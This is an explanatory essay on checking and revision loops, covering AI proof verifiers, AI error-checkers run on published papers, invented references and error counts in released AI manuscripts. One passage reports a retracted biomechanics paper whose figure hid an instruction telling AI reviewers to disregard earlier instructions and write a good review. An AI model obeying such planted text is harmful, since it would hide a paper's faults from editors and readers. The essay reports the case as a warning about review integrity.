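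The verifier still saved the mathematicians from reading answers to almost 500 other problems. Feng and colleagues also say that the November 2025 model they used was substantially weaker than its January 2026 successor. With newer models, they ran Aletheia twice on ten problems from mathematicians' current research. It returned six answers each time, and most of the experts consulted judged nine of the 12 answers correct.

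Mechanical tests can produce the same kind of selection. Some systems use a language model to turn a practical problem, such as sending water through a network of reservoirs, into equations and a program that solves them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opt-Verifier* that earlier revision loops changed this work mainly when the program failed to run. But a program can run even if its equations allow more water to leave a reservoir than enters it, and the loop then stops with a wrong answer.

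### Clean passes, outside tests and a different final checker

Requiring a proof to pass several checks helps when the verifier misses errors at random. The table shows how often a flawed proof would pass every check if the checks were independent.

| Chance of noticing the flaw in one check | Passes 1 check | Passes 5 checks | Passes 64 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 1% | Almost never |
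| 5% | 95% | 77% | 4% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Requiring five clean passes, as Huang and Yang's loop does, protects well against flaws the verifier usually notices, but little against those it rarely notices and not at all against those it can't recognize. Huang and Yang say that their verifier seldom misses critical errors and that a few more checks would probably catch any it did miss, but they did not measure how often it misses them.

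Strict rules also reject correct work. If a verifier raises a false alarm in 5% of its checks of a correct proof, that proof has a 77% chance of passing five checks but only a 4% chance of passing 64. A rule of 64 clean passes, like the one Shao and colleagues used, is therefore practical only if false alarms are very rare. Otherwise, the loop will keep revising correct proofs.

Outside tests can catch errors that a model would miss on its own. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) connected language models to an algebra program that checks equations as the models write them. When the two sides of an equation don't match, the program deletes everything after that equation and adds a note that the line is wrong, and the model continues from there. On 2,700 problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B from 62.4% to 68.0%. Two smaller models gained 1.4 and 3.0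 percentage points.

The models wrote only 6% to 7% more text, far less than a second attempt would have required. The gains came almost entirely from answers in which the algebra program had found an error. The program can't check whether a correct equation is relevant to the problem, so it gives no warning when a model misreads the question or uses the wrong method.

Adding a different kind of check can cover some of these gaps. Besides running the program, Liu and colleagues' system checks whether the equations match the original problem description and whether the solution makes practical sense. It solved 64.3% of the problems in five test sets, compared with 50.6% for OptiMUS, an earlier system that revised its work mainly in response to program errors. Some of the gain may come from the extra model calls these checks require.

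Another remedy is to give the final check to a verifier that took no part in the loop. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the system Rethlas writes and revises a proof in ordinary language until its own verifier approves it. A second system, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean, which can reject an invalid step that the first verifier would approve every time. But Archon also fills gaps as it translates, so the original text may still be faulty even if the Lean version passes.

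A report's final checker could be a person or a model whose weaknesses differ from those of the loop's verifier. If the draft goes back for revision whenever the final checker objects, that checker becomes part of the loop, and the process begins to select for errors that both checkers miss.

### One careful check or several rounds

The earlier example of repeated repairs shows when a loop might be worth the effort. The report starts with 20 defects, each reading finds half of those present, and some repairs and false alarms create new defects. Suppose a reading and a revision each take one unit of effort. The officer could read the same draft several times and then revise it once, or work in a loop, revising after each reading.

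| Budget | Defects left after several readings and one revision | Defects left after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 units | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 units | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 8 units | 7.6 | 3.7 |

With four units, one careful check is slightly better because it finds more of the original defects before the revision. With six or more, the loop is better because it can catch failed repairs and new defects. Without false alarms, the two methods would be nearly equal at six units, leaving 4.5 and 4.3 defects, and the loop would be better at eight, leaving 2.6 defects compared with 4.1 for the single check. These figures assume that every defect is equally easy to find and that the readings are independent.

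A loop can also use less computation by stopping early when a draft needs little work. *CoRefine* (2026) uses signs of the model's confidence to decide whether to continue. It averaged between 1.4 and 4.8 rounds per problem and used a quarter to a half of the computation needed to vote on a fixed number of answers. However, a model that is confident in a wrong answer will stop too soon.

The experiments that come closest to equalizing computation support loops when a strong model checks its proofs in a separate step and when an outside test that takes little computation can identify errors. Small models do better when they use the same computation for new attempts instead of criticizing their own answers. But all of these experiments measured how many problems a system solved. No published experiment appears to start with documents containing several known defects and compare one careful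 check with a revision loop that uses the same total computation. Such an experiment would have to count new defects as well as old ones, because a loop that removes ten planted errors and adds four reduces the total by only six.

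## Records of checking in use

In ordinary use, nobody has a list of the errors in a document, but rechecking work that has already passed a check can reveal some errors the first check missed. Peer-reviewed papers are useful for this because anyone can read them again.

### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a program called the AI Correctness Checker and ran it on 2,500 peer-reviewed papers. The papers came from two leading AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal TMLR.

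The Checker first uses GPT-5 to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions, leaving out matters of judgment such as originality. In a second pass, GPT-5 deletes entries it classifies as false alarms and marks any mistake that might change a result or mislead a reader. A smaller model sorts the mistakes into four kinds, and GPT-5 proposes corrections where it can. The process costs less than 50 cents per paper.

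The Checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. To find out how many were real, the researchers randomly selected 60 papers with at least one mistake marked as potentially serious. They examined all 316 reported mistakes in these papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They may have been lenient because they were judging their own program, but many of the mistakes were hard to dispute. For example, one paper gave the number of steps in a calculation as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table, much like the two figures for running costs in the swimming-pool report.

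The researchers considered 86 of the 263 mistakes serious. One, in a proof about controlling a system, invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results. The Checker had marked only 62 of the 86 as serious, so an author who read only those would have missed the other 24.

Some false alarms came from converting the papers to plain text. In one case the conversion lost a square root sign, and the Checker flagged a formula that was correct in the original.

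The researchers also tested the proposed corrections on 240 confirmed mistakes. The Checker offered a correction for 207 of them, and 157 were right, which is 76% of the corrections offered but only 65% of the mistakes. An author who accepted every correction would have made about 50 bad fixes.

### From mistakes found to mistakes present

The 263 confirmed mistakes amount to 4.4 per paper, but the Checker must have missed some. To estimate its recall, Bianchi and colleagues took five papers that team members had co-written, made three copies of each and planted six errors in every copy. They ran the Checker three times on each copy. On average it found 60% of the 90 planted errors, with rates ranging from 54% for wrong cross-references to 67% for mathematical errors.

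If the Checker finds natural mistakes at the same 60% rate, the 60 papers contained about 7.3 mistakes each (4.4/0.6). These papers were not typical, since only about 27% of the 2,500 had a mistake marked as potentially serious. If the precision of 83.2% held for the whole collection, about 3.9 of the 4.66 mistakes reported per paper were real, and about 6.5 were present.

With only 90 planted errors, the true recall could easily be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which changes the estimates considerably.

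| Papers | Real mistakes found per paper | Present if recall is 50% | If 60% | If 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 papers examined by people | 4.4 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| All 2,500, assuming the same precision | 3.9 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.5 |

A larger uncertainty is whether recall on planted errors applies to natural ones. In Mahmud's test on hardware designs, models missed natural errors about three times as often as planted ones. If the Checker's recall on natural errors were 40%, the 60 papers would have contained 11 errors each.

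The estimate could also be too high. Each altered copy had six planted errors as well as its natural mistakes, perhaps a dozen in all. A checker that reports about the same number of mistakes in every paper would have lower recall on these copies than on ordinary papers.

The Checker's reports show a hint of this tendency, because its lists of mistakes seem to be more alike than the papers are. The average of 4.66 mistakes per paper has a standard error of 0.04, which for 2,500 papers implies a standard deviation of about 2. If every paper had the same expected number of mistakes and the counts varied only by chance, the standard deviation would be about 2.2. Real papers differ in length, in how much mathematics they contain and in how carefully their authors worked, so the number of mistakes should vary more than that.

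The altered copies could provide a direct test, because each still contains the original paper's natural mistakes. If the Checker reported fewer of those mistakes after the researchers planted six more errors, the planted errors would be crowding them out. Running the Checker once on each of the five originals and 15 copies would cost less than ten dollars.

None of these figures shows how well the peer reviewers did, because we don't know how many mistakes the papers had before review. A paper left with seven mistakes could have started with ten, of which reviewers caught 30%, or with 70, of which they caught 90%. The first case is more likely given the experiments with planted errors, in which reviewers typically found a third or fewer of the major ones. But most peer reviewers don't try to check every formula.

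### Why the count rose

The average number of mistakes the Checker reported per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 for NeurIPS, from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 for ICLR, and from 5.0 in 2022–2023 to 5.5 in 2025 for TMLR.

Some of the rise at NeurIPS might be due to longer files, since the conference didn't require authors to include appendices in the main document until 2024–2025. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the check on only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, and the average still rose.

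A change in the Checker's accuracy is unlikely to explain the whole increase. At the overall precision, about 3.2 of the 3.8 mistakes reported for 2021 would be real. If the real number had stayed at 3.2 while reports rose to 5.9, precision would have fallen to 54%. For better recall to explain the increase instead, recall would have had to rise from 60% to 93%. But the researchers did not measure precision and recall separately for each year, so smaller changes in both could account for part of the trend.

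Bianchi and colleagues point to competitive deadlines and overworked reviewers. ICLR received 1,013 submissions for 2018 and 19,619 for 2026. Published papers would contain more mistakes if authors made more or reviewers caught fewer, and a count made after publication can't separate the two.

### Invented references and a hidden instruction

Finding a mistake in a proof takes expertise, but published papers also contain faults that anyone could find with a simple search. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a biomechanics paper with a hidden instruction for AI reviewers to disregard their earlier instructions and write a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters the same color as the graph. If a reviewer had given the paper to a language model, the instruction could have kept the model from reporting any of the paper's other faults. The publisher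 later retracted the paper.

Invented references are easier to see. In May 2026 the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an opinion piece about academic freedom by its two editors and its deputy editor. Retraction Watch found that at least nine of the piece's 31 references cited articles that did not exist or gave the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, retracted the piece in November, after the editors' answers did not resolve its questions about the references. Editorials often get less outside review than research papers, so this case is better evidence about a journal's own checks than about peer review.

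Looking up a few references would probably have stopped publication. Someone who chose five of the 31 at random would have had an 85% chance of picking at least one of the nine faulty ones. If only one reference had been faulty, the chance would have been 16%. Having several errors made it much easier to discover that something was wrong, but finding all nine would still have meant looking up nearly every reference.

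Invented references also tend to share a cause, such as a list that a chatbot wrote and nobody verified, so finding one is a good reason to check the rest. A reader who reports the first invented reference and stops may miss the errors that were easiest to predict.

Citations of nonexistent articles appear to be becoming more common. According to Retraction Watch, Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and published their results in a letter to *The Lancet*. About one paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent article in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Most journals in PubMed use peer review, so reviewers probably missed most of these references.

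The audit's figures measure prevalence, not how often several invented references occur together. Topaz and colleagues used AI to separate invented references from real ones with sloppy formatting. If the AI missed any invented references, the true rates would be higher.

### Counterexamples in mathematics papers

AI may be removing errors from papers as well as adding them. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger on the blog Proofs and Prompts, describes MathArena's survey of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share work before peer review. GPT-6.1 Sol picked out the main theorems of each paper and looked for counterexamples, cases in which a theorem is false. MathArena then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

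| Result | 656 papers, January 2025–July 2026 | 137 papers, August–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample found | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the meaning is clear but the wording leaves a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error that requires reworking a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The increase in papers with no counterexample is too large to be due to chance. The fall in major errors is much less certain, because 1.5% of 137 papers is only two papers. The true rate for August and September could be as high as about 5%.

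Gehrunger's preferred explanation is that some authors had already run their drafts through an AI model and fixed what it found, as many colleagues have told Gehrunger they do. But this explanation requires a lot of checking. The share of papers with a counterexample fell from 64% to 39%, so if nothing else changed, authors must have removed every counterexample from about four in ten of the papers that would otherwise have had one.

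More than a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI in those two months. If a quarter of authors had run a perfect check, the share with no counterexample would have risen to only 52%. Some authors may have checked a draft without mentioning it, and others may have acknowledged AI for help with writing rather than for checking their theorems.

Major errors fell by about three quarters, minor errors by nearly half and edge cases by about a fifth, which is consistent with authors checking their papers and fixing serious mistakes but leaving small gaps in wording. However, each paper appears only once in the table, presumably under its worst problem. If authors fixed a minor error in a paper that also had a gap in wording, the paper would move to the edge-case row, which makes the number of edge cases look more stable than it was.

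Gehrunger also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments written by AI. If so, the newer papers could be as faulty as the older ones, but GPT-6.1 Sol would find fewer of their errors.

The two groups of papers may differ in other ways. A paper with fewer or narrower theorems gives the model fewer opportunities to find a counterexample, and two months of papers may have a different mix of subjects from the previous 19. Other mathematicians have also had longer to point out mistakes in the older papers, and GPT-6.1 Sol may have learned about some of those mistakes in training. It would be better to compare papers from the same months and subjects, after asking their authors whether they had run an AI check. Comparing each author's draft from before the check with the version posted afterward would be better still.

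If a theorem is true, searching for counterexamples will not reveal a mistake in its proof. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes a 2023 paper co-written with a former student. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of one theorem described some of the objects in it incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to be true.

### One sign error in three manuscripts

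On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It later withdrew three of them because of a single wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

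Errors in ordinary documents can spread in the same way. Suppose the council uses the pool report's incorrect 12% rise in visits to prepare a budget forecast and a staffing plan. Both would be wrong even if every calculation in them were right. A colleague who carefully checked only the staffing plan's arithmetic would not find the error.

A paper's risk of failure grows with the number of results it relies on. Suppose each paper in a collection has an independent 1% chance of containing a fatal error of its own. A paper that relies on ten others is sound only if all 11 are free of such errors, and the probability of that is 0.99¹¹, or about 90%. Its risk of failure is therefore about ten times that of a paper that relies on no others. It makes sense, then, to check the most widely used results first.

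OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) and revised 14 others, so 2.4% needed some change. Retraction Watch notes that the revisions included repaired proofs and corrected statements, but not every change was to the mathematics, since one corrected an outdated citation. The 0.4% is not an error rate, because it counts one defect three times and omits the faulty papers that OpenAI could repair.

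These figures also cover only the first day or so, when hardly anyone could have read most of the manuscripts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that more errors would probably turn up. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI's notes included a warning about possible mistakes in results without formal proofs.

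About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena wrote that, as of mid-November, nobody had systematically confirmed that the code compiled and that its theorems matched those in the papers, though there was no reason to expect failures. In about 38 cases, the code clearly did not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. Even if that code is perfect, the rest of the argument could still contain a mistake.

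The number of withdrawals also depends on how many people check the papers. A paper on a famous problem may attract dozens of experts within a week, while a paper on an obscure one may have no careful readers for years. If OpenAI withdraws more manuscripts in the coming months, it will be because people know more about the collection, not because the collection has become less reliable.

Journals' own records are no better as a count of errors. Castillo-Ramirez writes that mathematicians often know about mistakes that no journal has corrected. The former student had noticed the problem in the 2023 paper months before ChatGPT found it, but a survey of published corrections would have missed it both times.

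### Bugs found after a code review

Many software bugs eventually cause trouble, which gives software one advantage over mathematics as a source of evidence. Suppose an AI reviewer finds 30 real bugs in a company's new code before release, and over the next year users and programmers find 20 more that it missed. The reviewer's recall was at most 30/50, or 60%. If another ten missed bugs turn up in the second year, that maximum falls to 50%.

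The figure can only fall over time, because some bugs remain undiscovered. To calculate it, someone must trace each later bug to the change that introduced it. Otherwise, bugs that programmers added after the review would be counted as ones the reviewer missed.

Paina and colleagues used this kind of record when they compared models' reports with the bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. But they ran the models on old copies of the code, so nobody was acting on the reports. In daily use, a programmer may fix a reported bug, dismiss the report or rewrite the whole section, and each choice affects which bugs can turn up later. A useful log would include both dismissed and accepted reports, so that a later failure could show whether a dismissal had been a mistake.

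Companies can more easily count how often programmers accept an AI reviewer's comments. A high acceptance rate suggests good precision, although programmers may accept harmless suggestions just to move on. The rate doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed, so a reviewer that made only one correct comment a month would have a perfect rate.

### Checking what the checker passed

The number of undetected errors is unknown in all these records, largely because it takes much less work to confirm a reported error than to establish that there are no others. If someone says that a lemma fails when n is 2 and shows why, a mathematician can confirm it in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It reported mistakes in five of them, and all five were real, but Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many it missed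 in the other papers.

In their main check, Bianchi and colleagues examined every mistake that the Checker reported in the 60 papers, but they too did not search those papers for mistakes it had missed. So they had to estimate recall from errors they planted themselves.

A more direct method is to choose some documents at random, including ones the checker passed, and have experts examine them in full. In the MathArena survey, GPT-6.1 Sol found no counterexample in 317 papers. If experts thoroughly checked 50 of these and found every main theorem true, they could reasonably conclude that at most about 6% of the 317 contained a false main theorem. Checking 50 papers at several weeks each would take one expert years.

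A smaller sample would give a rougher estimate, but even ten papers would be enough to detect a very poor check. If 30% of the papers the model passed contained a false theorem, there would be a 97% chance that a sample of ten would contain at least one of them. The experts could miss errors too. If two of them read each paper separately, Pólya's formula could estimate how many errors both had missed, though the estimate would probably be too low.
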